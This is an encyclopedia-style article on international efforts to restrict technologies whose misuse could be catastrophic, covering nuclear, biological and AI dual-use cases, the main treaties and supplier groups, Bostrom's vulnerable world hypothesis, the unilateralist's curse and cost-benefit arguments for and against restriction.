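# International restriction of technologies whose misuse could be catastrophic

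## Which technologies and which restrictions are at issue

International restriction of dangerous technology is a joint effort by states to stop, delay or limit the development or spread of a technology because it could be misused. Governments have done this by signing treaties, conducting inspections, refusing to sell equipment, withholding research funding and, occasionally, bombing facilities.

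For most of history, efforts to restrict dangerous technologies concerned conduct in war. *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies* (Trager, 2022) notes that the Catholic Church tried in the twelfth century to stop Christians from shooting projectiles at one another, and that the Hague Convention of 1899 outlawed poison gas, bombs dropped from balloons and expanding bullets. After 1945, with nuclear weapons, governments began to treat the spread of a technology in peacetime as a danger in itself. That idea had few precedents. One was the Washington Naval Treaty, which briefly limited the size of warships between the world wars. The spread of a weapon, or of the means to make it, to new states or groups is usually called proliferation.

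Catastrophic misuse means deliberate use that could kill millions of people or do comparable damage to civilisation. This definition excludes most weapons, though the threshold is rough. Wilson's *Minimizing Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks from Emerging Technologies through International Law* repeats a rule of thumb that an event that kills 10,000 people is not a global catastrophe, while one that kills 10 million is. Wilson also counts accidents, which the term "misuse" leaves out.

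### Dual use, and what a weapon-maker lacks

Dual-use technology is knowledge, material or equipment that can be used both for peaceful purposes and for weapons. Taken literally, this definition covers nearly everything. Tucker (2010) points out in *Double-Edged Innovations* that even a hammer can be a murder weapon, and therefore considers only innovations that would add to the destructive power already available. Even these innovations differ greatly in how far anyone can control them, depending mostly on whether a weapon-maker needs something scarce.

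Uranium enrichment is the clearest case. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors use fuel with 3 to 5 per cent, and a bomb needs around 90. The same gas centrifuges can produce both. They spin uranium gas so fast that the heavier isotope drifts outwards, and the operator passes the lighter fraction to the next machine. About seven in every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium are uranium-235. Removing 860 of the other atoms leaves seven in 140, or 5 per cent, which is reactor fuel. Removing another 132 leaves seven in eight, which is close to bomb material. This count ignores losses and is only a loose guide to effort, but it shows why a state that enriches uranium for electricity has already done most of the enrichment needed for a weapon.

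The scarce part of a nuclear bomb is the fissile material, either highly enriched uranium or plutonium separated from spent reactor fuel. A bomb-maker also needs a design, precise explosives and a means of delivery. According to Tucker, fissile material is controllable because it does not exist in nature, is expensive to produce, has few civilian uses and emits radiation that instruments can detect at a distance. About ten years ago, Harris's *Concluding Observations* counted 15 countries with plants for enrichment or for separating plutonium, and fewer than ten that supplied the technology. Harris adds that work on the non-nuclear parts of a bomb has no comparable detectable signature, which is why controls concentrate on the material.

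The position with pathogens is almost the reverse. Bacteria and viruses occur in nature and multiply by themselves, so nobody can keep an inventory of them as one can of plutonium. Thousands of laboratories handle them for good reasons. Harris counted more than 125 agents and toxins on the control list of the main supplier group. A weapon requires a virulent strain, the means to grow it in quantity without spoiling it, and a way to spread it. The scarce resource is the skill to do all of this. In the early 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, university-trained scientists and costly equipment. By Tucker's account, it acquired a harmless vaccine strain of anthrax by mistake, failed to cultivate botulinum toxin, and hurt nobody with either. (Its nerve gas, made in smaller amounts than planned, killed 19.) But one group's failure thirty years ago is weak evidence about what another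 group could do. Harris thinks that weapons-grade production and dissemination remain harder than most people believe, but also that new methods are making modified pathogens easier and cheaper to create. An agent that passes from person to person would also do part of the spreading itself.

Large AI models are at issue partly because they might supply skills that people seeking to cause harm lack. A model is a file of numbers, called weights, that a developer produces by training on enormous quantities of text and other data. A model that helps a hospital find security flaws in its software can also help an intruder find them, and answers to virology questions can likewise serve both legitimate and harmful purposes. To misuse a model, a person needs a capable one, a way around its refusals and some chips to run it on. The scarce input is the compute needed for training. Compute is the computing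 power used to train or run an AI system, counted in operations or in chips. The largest training runs have passed 10²⁶ operations. A data-centre chip of the 2022 generation sustains perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so a run of that size would take a single chip about 8,000 years. It would take 30,000 chips a little over three months, but few organisations can assemble a cluster that large unnoticed.

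Copying the finished weights, however, takes minutes. Trager makes the same distinction for autonomous weapons, where swarms of hardware need a large organisation behind them but software "spreads easily through copying". Harris ranks nuclear technology as the easiest to govern, followed by biology and then information technology. The information technology Harris had in mind was cyber weapons, which need no special materials. A large AI model is near the nuclear end of this scale while a developer is training it, but moves to the hardest end once its weights are public. The compute needed to reach a given capability also falls as methods improve, so scarce compute limits access to that capability only temporarily.

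### Five places to put a restriction

A restriction can apply to research, development, possession, transfer or use. Restrictions on research limit what scientists may investigate. Denmark and Israel, for instance, require official review before certain biological experiments. Development means turning knowledge into a working weapon, and possession means keeping that weapon. Restrictions on transfer prohibit passing the weapon or its ingredients to someone else. The choice of which activities to restrict matters most for dual-use goods. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) forbids most of its members to acquire a bomb but lets them own centrifuges that could help make one, and many of the disputes about the treaty arise from this difference.

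Bans on using a weapon come before bans on developing and possessing it because they require states to give up less. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited only the use, not the possession, of biological weapons, according to *Biological Weapons Convention* by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs. A ban on development and possession followed in the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which opened for signature in 1972. A state that promises only not to use a weapon first can keep a stockpile in case the other side cheats, and many parties to the protocol expressly reserved the right to reply in kind. An attack also tends to be noticed, and the victim has every reason to report it. A promise not to develop or possess the weapon rules out the stockpile, and checking that promise means looking inside laboratories, where work on a vaccine and work on a weapon can be hard to tell apart. The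 BWC's ban depends on purpose, since it allows biological agents in types and quantities that have a peaceful or protective justification.

The easier ban also achieves less. Britain, France, Germany and the Soviet Union had all joined the protocol by 1930, and Tucker lists all four among the countries that worked on offensive biological weapons before or during the Second World War. This work did not break the protocol. Governments did accept the harder bargain in the BWC, but Trager argues that the sacrifice was small because some powerful states thought biological and chemical weapons less effective than others they already had. The BWC is therefore not proof that governments came to accept the harder bargain in general.

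### Who can bind whom

No single body represents "the community of nations". The closest to an authority over all states is the UN Security Council, which has 15 members, five of them permanent (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States). Under Article 25 of the UN Charter, every UN member agrees to carry out the council's decisions. Once the council has found a threat to the peace under Article 39, it can order states to cut trade, transport, communications and diplomatic relations with a country (Article 41), and if it judges such measures inadequate, it can take military action (Article 42). It can also make general rules, such as Resolution 1540 of 2004, which requires every state, whatever treaties it has joined, to adopt and enforce laws that forbid non-state groups from making, acquiring or transferring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

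A Security Council decision needs nine votes in favour and none against from a permanent member, so in practice the council cannot act against any of the five permanent members or a state that one of them chooses to protect. The veto also affects treaties. A party to the BWC that suspects another of cheating may complain to the council, but any permanent member can veto an investigation, as the Arms Control Association's *The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) At A Glance* explains.

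The General Assembly, where every country has a vote, can discuss disarmament and make recommendations, but it cannot order states to act on such matters. In October 2026, for example, 163 states backed a resolution in one of its committees calling for negotiations on a binding instrument on autonomous weapons. The next month a conference in Geneva, which works by consensus, agreed only to spend two years developing an instrument and to leave its legal nature open, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

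Treaties bind only the states that join them. According to UNODA's *Universalization Toolkit for the Biological Weapons Convention* (2026), 189 states belong to the convention. Egypt, Haiti, Somalia and Syria have signed but not ratified it, and Chad, Djibouti, Eritrea and Israel have neither signed nor ratified it. A member can also leave if it decides for itself that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. Treaties affect scientists and companies mainly through national law, which each government has to pass and enforce.

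Supplier clubs, groups of exporting countries that agree on lists of sensitive goods and on when to refuse a sale, are looser still. The Missile Technology Control Regime's website describes it as an informal political understanding that imposes no legal obligations. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers conventional arms and dual-use goods, leaves each decision to sell or refuse to the exporting state alone, according to its *About Us* page. The chair of the Australia Group (2026), which deals with chemical and biological items, stresses members' "sovereign control" over licensing. The legal limits on an exporter come from its own country's law. Countries outside these clubs have no obligations to them but may be unable to find a seller. Some copy the lists voluntarily, as Albania and Montenegro did with the Australia Group's in 2025.

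Finally, states sometimes act together without any mandate. The Proliferation Security Initiative, a group that cooperates to intercept shipments of weapons materials, is a mild case, and the 2003 invasion of Iraq was an extreme one. Such a coalition can direct its own companies and armed forces but cannot place a legal duty on anyone else. Article 2(4) of the UN Charter prohibits force against another state's territory or independence, so a coalition that uses force has to justify it, usually by claiming self-defence.

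### Rogue, autarkic and autarchic actors

American officials made "rogue state" a common phrase in the 1990s, chiefly for Iran, Iraq, Libya and North Korea. It means a government said to defy international rules and threaten others. The State Department replaced it with "states of concern" in 2000, and the next administration brought it back. The label has no legal meaning, because the UN Charter has no category of outlaw country and the Security Council acts on threats to the peace. Critics also object that governments apply it selectively. Israel has joined neither the NPT nor the BWC, and Washington has never called it rogue. In June 2026 the Australia Group was concerned about chemical and biological activities in Russia as well as Iran and North Korea, and Russia is a permanent member of the Security Council. Libya gave up its weapons programmes in 2003 after long negotiations, although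 the term suggests that bargaining with such states is useless. "Holdout" is a more useful term for most purposes. It means a state that refuses a particular restriction, leaves it or secretly breaks it. It implies nothing about the state's other conduct, so it can describe India, which has not joined the NPT but which few people would call a rogue state.

Autarky is economic self-sufficiency, and autarchy is absolute rule. Some dictionaries treat them as two spellings of one word, but they come from different Greek verbs, one meaning to suffice and the other to rule. Autarky weakens outside pressure, because sanctions and export controls work by taking away something the target buys or sells. An autarchic ruler also faces less pressure at home, because he can shift the hardship of sanctions onto people who cannot vote him out, and no newspaper or court is free to expose a secret laboratory.

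Autocracy and autarky need not go together. Saudi Arabia is an absolute monarchy that depends on trade, while India was an electoral democracy with high tariffs when it tested its first nuclear device in 1974. Aum Shinrikyo obeyed one man but bought its equipment from ordinary suppliers, so a watchful seller might have stopped it even though internal dissent would not have. North Korea comes closest to combining both conditions. Autarky is also a matter of degree and depends on which goods are considered. A country that imports half its food but builds its own centrifuges is self-sufficient in the way that matters for making a bomb.

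### The main treaties and supplier groups

Nearly every state belongs to the three big treaties. The United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference* (2026) puts the NPT's membership at 191 parties, including North Korea despite its announced withdrawal. The Chemical Weapons Convention had 193 parties when its members met in November 2026, TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague* reported. The Arms Control Association lists the four states outside it as Egypt, North Korea, South Sudan and Israel, which has signed but not ratified it. The supplier groups are much smaller. The two nuclear groups are the Zangger Committee, which interprets the NPT's export clause, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group (2026), which also covers dual-use goods.

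| Agreement | Year* | Subject | Members | Inspected? | Source for membership |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1970 | Nuclear weapons | 191 | Yes, by the International Atomic Energy Agency, in states without nuclear weapons | United Nations |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 1975 | Biological and toxin weapons | 189 | No | UNODA |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1997 | Chemical weapons | 193 | Yes, by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons | TASS |
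| Zangger Committee | 1971–74 | Nuclear exports | 39 | No | Nuclear Suppliers Group |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | 1975 | Nuclear and related dual-use exports | 48 | No | Nuclear Suppliers Group |
| Australia Group | 1985 | Chemical and biological exports | 42 and the EU | No | Australia Group |
| Missile Technology Control Regime | 1987 | Missile and drone exports | 35 | No | MTCR |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | 1996 | Conventional arms and dual-use exports | 42 | No | Wassenaar Arrangement |

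*Entry into force for treaties, foundation for supplier groups.

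## The case for restricting a technology before it is misused

The treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons came after armies had used both. The argument for acting sooner starts from the premise that research may one day give a small group, or one person, the means to kill enormous numbers of people. Nobody can take an invention back once others know of it, and the more people have such a means, the more likely it is that one of them will use it, out of malice or bad judgement. Punishment does not deter someone who is willing to die, and a society cannot learn by trial and error from a disaster it may not survive. Governments also take years to agree on controls. If these premises are right, a restriction adopted only after the first attack will come too late, at least for the worst technologies.

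### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In 2019 the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, compared invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. White balls are beneficial technologies and grey ones are harmful or mixed. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one so far, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy.

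Bostrom's main illustration is a thought experiment called "easy nukes". In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction. Bostrom imagines that a bomb needed no scarce fissile material, and that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Physicists in 1933 knew nothing that ruled this out. In that world, Szilard could not have warned his colleagues without spreading the secret. A government could have closed every physics department, but the expelled students would have wondered why, and some would have worked it out. Scientists abroad would have discovered it independently. Governments would have started confiscating all glass and batteries only after several cities had been destroyed. In Bostrom's optimistic ending, people abandon the cities and live without electricity or glass under constant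 police surveillance.

The hypothesis itself is that the urn contains at least one black ball. In its precise form, it holds that if technological development continues, people will at some point attain "a set of capabilities" that "make the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless civilisation "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

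- States cannot watch their populations closely enough to stop nearly every individual or small group from carrying out a seriously illegal act.
- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems when vital security interests are at stake.
- Motives vary widely. Many people and states act from self-interest, and a few people, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

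Devastation here means the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, now about 1.2 billion people, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The threshold for catastrophic misuse is much lower, at millions of deaths, so a technology could justify a restriction even if it fell far short of being a black ball.

Bostrom calls the hypothesis an open question and says only that nobody should be confident it is false. It would be hard to refute because it sets no date. Even after a thousand safe years, the next technology invented could devastate civilization.

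### Which dangers a limit on development could reach

Bostrom sorts the possible vulnerabilities into four types by who does the damage and why. The last column below applies his types to restrictions on development.

| Type | How the devastation happens | Bostrom's example | What a limit on development could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A few people with destructive motives get a weapon that is easy to make | "Easy nukes" | Delay the weapon, or keep a necessary ingredient scarce |
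| 2a | Powerful states have strong incentives to use a destructive capability | A nuclear first strike that leaves the attacker safe | A good deal, if the few capable states agree and can check on one another |
| 2b | Very many people each do slight damage for private gain | A much worse form of global warming | Little, because the technology is useful to nearly everyone; limits on its use fit better |
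| 0 | A technology has a hidden danger and nobody intends harm | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | Buy time for study, if anyone suspects the danger |

Only Types 1 and 2a involve deliberate destruction by someone with the means to cause it. In Type 1, a technology that is harder to use can still threaten civilisation if it is destructive enough. If five semi-skilled people could build a small nuclear device in a year, most cities would probably survive. If the same five could make a pathogen that kills billions from a single release, Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably fall within a few years. A restriction on such a weapon has to hold almost everywhere until a defence exists, because a single release would be catastrophic.

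A Type 2a restriction has to bind far fewer parties, but those parties have the most to gain from cheating, and some of them can veto any action by the Security Council.

### Giving up some lines of research

Restricting development is one of four responses Bostrom considers. The others are changing people's motives, policing them far more closely and building strong global governance. He relies mostly on policing and governance, and largely leaves aside the dangers of the surveillance this would require.

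He rejects a general halt to technology. He counts scientific ideas and ways of organising people as technologies, so a complete halt would mean stopping nearly all invention everywhere. He considers that unrealistic and thinks the resulting stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. But he accepts narrower restrictions where the danger is large and little would be lost. Even a technology that is bound to arrive can be worth delaying if a defence might arrive first, an idea he calls differential technological development. Even if somebody else would make a discovery anyway, a scientist's decision to pursue it still affects when it happens, and in some cases a month could matter.

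Bostrom's example is laser enrichment of uranium. *SILEX*, an article from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains the leading process. A finely tuned infrared laser acts slightly more on uranium-235 than on uranium-238 in a fast stream of uranium gas, so later equipment can draw off gas slightly richer in uranium-235. Repeating this raises the concentration. A laser plant could be much smaller than a hall of centrifuges, and its developer says it would use less energy. That would weaken the main obstacle to making a bomb. Bostrom finds it hard to see how slightly cheaper nuclear power could compensate for that.

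Physicists tried to slow this technology. In November 2010 the American Physical Society petitioned the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to weigh the risk of proliferation before licensing it, according to Physics Today's *APS questions new uranium enrichment technology* (2012). R. Scott Kemp, whose article Bostrom cites, warned that a licence would be a watershed for proliferation and asked for a study first, as Ploughshares' *A Watershed Moment for Proliferation* (2012) reported. The NRC granted the licence in 2012. Low uranium prices, rather than any decision to hold the technology back, then stalled the project, and the company, Global Laser Enrichment, gave up the licence in January 2021 during a change of ownership.

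In September 2025 the company announced a successful large-scale demonstration. It has applied to build a plant in Kentucky, but the NRC had not made a licensing decision by 6 March (NRC, 2026).

The civilian benefits now look larger than Bostrom allowed. CSIS points out that the plant would recover fuel from depleted uranium that centrifuges cannot process economically, and that demand for uranium could double by 2040. CSIS also thinks inspectors might mistake a secret laser plant for an ordinary industrial building, although it sees the danger as coming from technically capable states rather than terrorist groups. It recommends tighter export controls and new inspection methods, not a halt. The case suggests that even a narrow curtailment has to come early, because companies and governments have more to lose from giving up the technology once the process works and governments want the fuel.

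A narrow curtailment also requires knowing which line of research is dangerous, but in the urn model nobody knows a ball's colour before drawing it. Bostrom admits this and suggests imagining that a ball's texture hints at its colour. The astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, objects more strongly to treating invention as random. He argues that technologies build on one another, so researchers could map where the dangerous ones lie and governments could control them at the source. Laser enrichment fits his view well, since the physicists' petition came 15 years before the large-scale demonstration, but a map would help much less with a surprise like easy nukes.

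Bostrom argues against waiting for a danger to become plain before restricting a technology, because governments may not act even then. Both superpowers accepted that nuclear war could annihilate them, yet decades of effort produced only limited disarmament. The gap between a discovery and its misuse might also be only days. He notes, however, that the Montreal Protocol dealt successfully with damage to the ozone layer. Governments may have less time to respond in the future. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that a burst of very rapid technological progress would raise the yearly risk of global catastrophe for many years, though some of the new technology would also protect against it.

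### The arithmetic of many holders

The premise that risk grows with the number of holders can be put as a formula. Suppose that *n* holders of a weapon each have the same probability *p* of using it in a given year, and that each acts independently of the others. One holder refrains with probability 1 − *p*, and all of them refrain with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance that at least one uses the weapon is therefore:

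1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If *p* is 0.1 per cent, nine holders (the number of states with nuclear weapons) give a risk of about 0.9 per cent a year, and a thousand holders give about 63 per cent. Extra years have the same effect as extra holders, so nine holders over a century give about 59 per cent. This *p* is only illustrative, because nobody has measured it. Even the number of holders, *n*, is uncertain for nuclear weapons. Bostrom cites Daniel Ellsberg, a former American war planner, who claimed that for much of the Cold War officers several ranks below the president had authority to launch.

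The formula gives a reason to act before a capability spreads. When few actors hold it, halving their number roughly halves the risk. With 10,000 holders and the same *p*, the yearly risk is 99.995 per cent, and removing half of them lowers it only to 99.3 per cent. Bostrom similarly guesses that halving the apocalyptic residual, the group with the motive to devastate civilisation, would cut Type 1 risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows, even to within several orders of magnitude, how many such people it would take to do so.

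The physician John Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, applied the formula to biotechnology. To estimate how many people could exploit a future genetic technique capable of ending civilisation, he counted authors with five or more papers on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015, and found about 180,000. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) calculates that if each had a one-in-a-million chance per year of causing a plague that ended civilisation, civilisation's median survival time would be 3.8 years. It also considers the objection that such a plague would take a lot of capital. If that reduced the number of capable entities to 2,755, the median would rise to 251 years.

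The difference between those two results comes entirely from the guess about *n*. Making, growing and spreading a weapon also takes much more than the ability to write papers on genetic techniques, as Aum Shinrikyo's failures suggest. Sotos's own definition counts only people who can do all three, so 180,000 is probably much too high for any weapon that takes more than laboratory skill.

The result also depends heavily on the assumption that holders act independently. If all thousand reacted identically to the same events, so that either everyone attacked or nobody did, the yearly risk would be only *p*, or 0.1 per cent, but a thousand attacks would occur in the same year. Shared uncertainty about *p* has a milder effect. If *p* is equally likely to be zero for everybody or 0.2 per cent for everybody, the average is still 0.1 per cent, but the yearly risk from a thousand holders falls from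 63 to about 43 per cent.

Differences between holders instead raise the risk. If 999 would never act and one certainly will, the average is again 0.1 per cent, but the risk is 100 per cent. Sotos states that any spread in *p* shortens survival, which is true of differences between holders around a fixed average but not of shared uncertainty. Such differences are a reason to screen who gets access to a dangerous capability, as well as to limit how many people do. A formula with a constant *p* also does not account for imitation. If one attack inspires others, *p* rises for everyone after the first attack.

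### The unilateralist's curse

The same arithmetic creates risk even among people who mean well. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group whose members all want what is best for everyone and differ only in their judgement. Each can act alone, for example by publishing the details of a dangerous virus, and does so if the action seems beneficial on balance. Whether the action happens therefore depends on the most optimistic member. If 20 countries could each cool the planet by spraying aerosols, and 19 thought it unwise, the twentieth could still go ahead.

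"The Unilateralist's Curse" models a group in which any member can take a step alone, and each perceives the step's true value plus a random error. Suppose a harmful step has a true value of −1, and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Each person then has about a 16 per cent chance of wrongly thinking the step worthwhile. The chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50 per cent with four people and 82 per cent with ten. The group is therefore biased towards action even though none of its members is. In a real case, the landowner Thomas Austin brought a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859, believing they could do little harm, when many others could have introduced rabbits and had not.

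Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies, such as sharing evidence before acting. People can also discount their own optimism. In one version of the model with four people, each should act only if the apparent benefit is at least one standard deviation above zero. Or they can defer to the group, for example by holding a majority vote. One argument for making restrictions international is that deferring to national law may not be enough, because the same problem arises among states, and the country that rates a technology most highly is the most likely to permit it.

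But the unilateralist's curse can also prevent restrictions. When any one party can block a joint decision, the party most pessimistic about it decides for everyone. Bostrom and colleagues give the Security Council veto as an example. If anyone can start a risky project but any of the Council's five permanent members can block a rule, there will tend to be too many such projects and too few rules.

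The model assumes that people's errors are independent. Scientists who read the same journals are likely to share many of their errors, which makes it less likely that only one of them is too optimistic but more likely that all of them are wrong. Bostrom and colleagues also raise a historical objection to their own argument. Much progress came from mavericks whom their contemporaries would have stopped, and Ellsberg would probably not have leaked the Pentagon Papers if he had deferred to colleagues with the same security clearance. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, an online reply, uses this concession against them. Bostrom and colleagues answer the objection by suggesting that successes may be easier to remember than failures, and that people in the past may have been too deferential for other reasons. The objection is strong for ordinary science but weaker for an irreversible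 step that could kill millions, because celebrated mavericks mostly took smaller risks with other people's lives.

### What protection would be worth

The Future of Humanity Institute's *Unprecedented Technological Risks* (2014), a policy brief by Nick Beckstead and six others, Bostrom among them, tried to put a price on the danger. It concluded that insurance against technological catastrophe is worth at least $200 billion a year. The calculation has four steps:

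1. The world produces $70 trillion a year. With no growth and a discount rate of 3 per cent, all future output has a present value of 70 ÷ 0.03, or about $2,333 trillion.
2. A global catastrophe would destroy a tenth of that, or $233 trillion.
3. The chance of such a catastrophe is 10 per cent over a century, or about 0.1 per cent a year.
4. The expected loss is 0.1 per cent of $233 trillion, or $233 billion a year, which the brief rounds down.

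The 10 per cent figure has the least support. It comes from *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), an informal poll of participants at an Oxford conference on the subject. The median participant saw a 10 per cent chance that a single engineered pandemic would kill at least a billion people before 2100, and a 5 per cent chance that superintelligent AI would. These estimates may be too high, because people who attend such a conference probably worry more than most, and the survey left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero. Sandberg and Bostrom advised treating the results with caution.

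A 2022 forecasting tournament produced lower numbers for engineered pathogens. According to *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, the median forecast of a catastrophe was 0.8 per cent among people with strong forecasting records and 3 per cent among specialists. Spreading those figures over a century and putting them into the brief's formula gives about $19 billion and $70 billion a year. These amounts cover only one of the technologies the brief addresses, so the total would be higher.

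The assumed loss of a tenth is more defensible. If world output fell by half for ten years and then recovered completely, which is roughly Bostrom's threshold for devastation, the loss would be about 13 per cent of the present value of all future output. The discount rate and the growth rate affect the estimate more. With growth of 1 per cent a year it rises to about $350 billion, and with no growth and a discount rate of 5 per cent it falls to $140 billion. The brief also omits any value for the lives lost beyond their economic output. Its figure is therefore an order-of-magnitude estimate at best, and plausible inputs give results from tens of billions to several hundred billion dollars a year.

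More recent work on biology uses a different method and estimates harm on a similar scale. GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* examines a scenario in which AI helps many more science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and plan an attack with it. The yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might then rise from 0.15 to 1.0 per cent. That would mean 12,000 more expected deaths a year, which GovAI values at about $100 billion.

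The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* asked 46 experts to estimate the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. Their median estimate was 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.25 per cent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza. Even with that AI capability, the estimate fell to 0.4 per cent if AI companies prevented users from bypassing their models' refusals and the law required makers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. These are opinions about hypothetical cases, but they imply that restrictions on access could remove about nine-tenths of the added risk.

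The 2014 brief gives four reasons why markets and individual states would provide too little protection. Safety from a global catastrophe is a public good, so most of the benefit of one country's spending goes to others. A country with 5 per cent of world output would gain less than $12 billion a year if the $233 billion risk disappeared, so it would not pay $20 billion alone to remove it. The risks are also unprecedented, and providing a public good requires all the parties to agree on its value, whereas a few far-sighted speculators can correct a market price. The costs of regulation fall on particular industries, which lobby against it, while the benefits are spread thinly and are invisible when regulation works. Finally, many of the people who would benefit are not yet born, and politicians face elections every few years.

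These reasons apply to vaccines and disease monitoring as much as to restrictions, and the brief recommends both. By its estimate, removing the entire risk would be worth only about a third of one per cent of world output a year. A restriction that removed a tenth of the risk should therefore cost no more than $23 billion a year, including the value of whatever the world lost by doing without the technology.

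## When a restriction does more harm than good

A price on safety says how much a restriction may cost only if the restriction works as its authors intend. It might instead make the remaining attacks worse, or send dangerous work to less careful people. A fair test therefore compares the total expected harm with and without the restriction. Governments should restrict a technology if the fall in expected harm exceeds the benefits forgone:

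*p*₀*H*₀ − *p*₁*H*₁ > *B*

Here *p*₀ is the yearly chance of a catastrophe without the restriction, and *H*₀ is the harm it would do. *p*₁ and *H*₁ are the same quantities with the restriction in force. *B* is the yearly value of the benefits lost because of the restriction, plus the yearly cost of enforcing it.

Suppose a catastrophe would do $100 trillion of harm. That is somewhat less than the world produces in a year, and it equals about 12 million deaths at the value GovAI put on a life. If a restriction cuts the yearly chance of the catastrophe from 1 per cent to 0.3 per cent, expected harm falls from $1 trillion to $300 billion a year. The restriction is then worth $700 billion a year, and it does more good than harm if the world loses less than that by doing without the technology.

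This calculation assumes that each attack does the same harm with or without the restriction. But if the restriction also weakens defences, for instance because fewer laboratories know how to make a vaccine, each remaining attack does more damage. If an attack costs $333 trillion, about 3.3 times as much as before, expected harm is back at $1 trillion. Above that, the restriction does net harm even if it gives up no benefits. If it gives up $400 billion in benefits a year, it does net harm once an attack costs more than twice as much as before.

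A leaky restriction can much more easily do more harm than good. If the yearly chance of an attack falls only to 0.9 per cent, the gain is $100 billion, and attacks need to become only 11 per cent more harmful to cancel it. Nobody knows any of these quantities well, but readers can use the test to identify which of them is disputed in each objection.

### Objections to restriction

A common complaint is that terrorist groups will ignore a ban on weapons research, so the ban may stop only honest scientists and leave *p*₁ close to *p*₀. But honest scientists can add to the danger without misusing anything, because they publish methods, train students and create a market for equipment. Restricting their work therefore also reduces the knowledge and equipment available to people who ignore the law. The size of this effect depends on the technology. Bostrom considers limits on access to materials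 and instruments a very good way to reduce some threats, but useless when the ingredients are everywhere. The complaint is therefore a weak argument against controls on enriched uranium, but a much stronger one against attempts to suppress an idea.

Restricted work may also move elsewhere. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, includes several versions of this problem in a list of ways a pause on AI could backfire. Developers might go underground or to less cooperative states, and an exemption for national security might shift work from civilian companies to the military, with less outside scrutiny. In the example, suppose the restriction ends 70 per cent of the dangerous work and the rest moves to places where misuse is three times as likely. The yearly chance is then 0.9 per cent instead of 0.3, and six-sevenths of the gain disappears. The best reply is that moving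 is slow and expensive. Specialists may refuse to go and suppliers may refuse to sell, and if a programme restarts abroad five years late, defenders have had five more years to prepare.

Defenders often need the same research as attackers. A vaccine developer has to study the pathogen, and a programmer has to find a flaw before fixing it. A restriction that stops this work raises *H*₁. Restrictions should therefore be selective where defensive and offensive work can be separated. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, suggest that supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may well reduce pandemic risk more than speeding up or slowing down all research. Where one experiment serves both attackers and defenders, timing also matters, because an attacker can use a published method at once, while a vaccine based on it still has to go through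 trials and manufacture.

Delay can also lead to deaths. Bostrom notes that about 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, and that advanced AI might prevent many of these deaths. But *B* should include only the deaths that the restricted technology would have prevented. That number is close to zero for laser enrichment of uranium, but could be enormous for a general advance in medicine. At GovAI's valuation of a life, $700 billion a year equals about 84,000 lives, so the restriction in the example would do more harm than good if it held back treatments that would save more people than that each year.

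Finally, forecasts of danger are often wrong. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) judges with hindsight that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments was premature, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and people learned a great deal from building them. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because even if the yearly chance of catastrophe had been 1 per cent, three harmless years would still have been 97 per cent likely. Forecasters also underestimate danger. The designers of the hydrogen bomb that the United States tested at Castle Bravo in 1954 expected it to yield 6 megatons. It yielded 15, and the fallout exposed more than a thousand people to serious levels of radiation (Nielsen, *Which Future?*, 2026).

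Regulators have difficulty getting better information about a technology from the scientists and companies that have most of it. Those groups often want to take the technology further than regulators do, and *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) notes that this gives them little incentive to report their private beliefs truthfully. Regulators who want larger budgets may have the opposite bias. Uncertainty alone doesn't justify either restricting or permitting a technology, because both decisions rely on a forecast.

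### Surveillance and concentrated power

Some restrictions could work only if the state watched nearly everyone. For technologies like "easy nukes", Bostrom's 2019 paper on the vulnerable world hypothesis describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones. Software interprets the recordings as they arrive and passes suspicious ones to an officer, who can question the wearer or send the police.

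Bostrom calculates that the system would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1 per cent of world output. For today's population that comes to about $1.1 trillion, more than the $700 billion that the restriction in the example is worth. Bostrom expects savings from reduced ordinary crime to cover the cost, but that depends on the system working as claimed.

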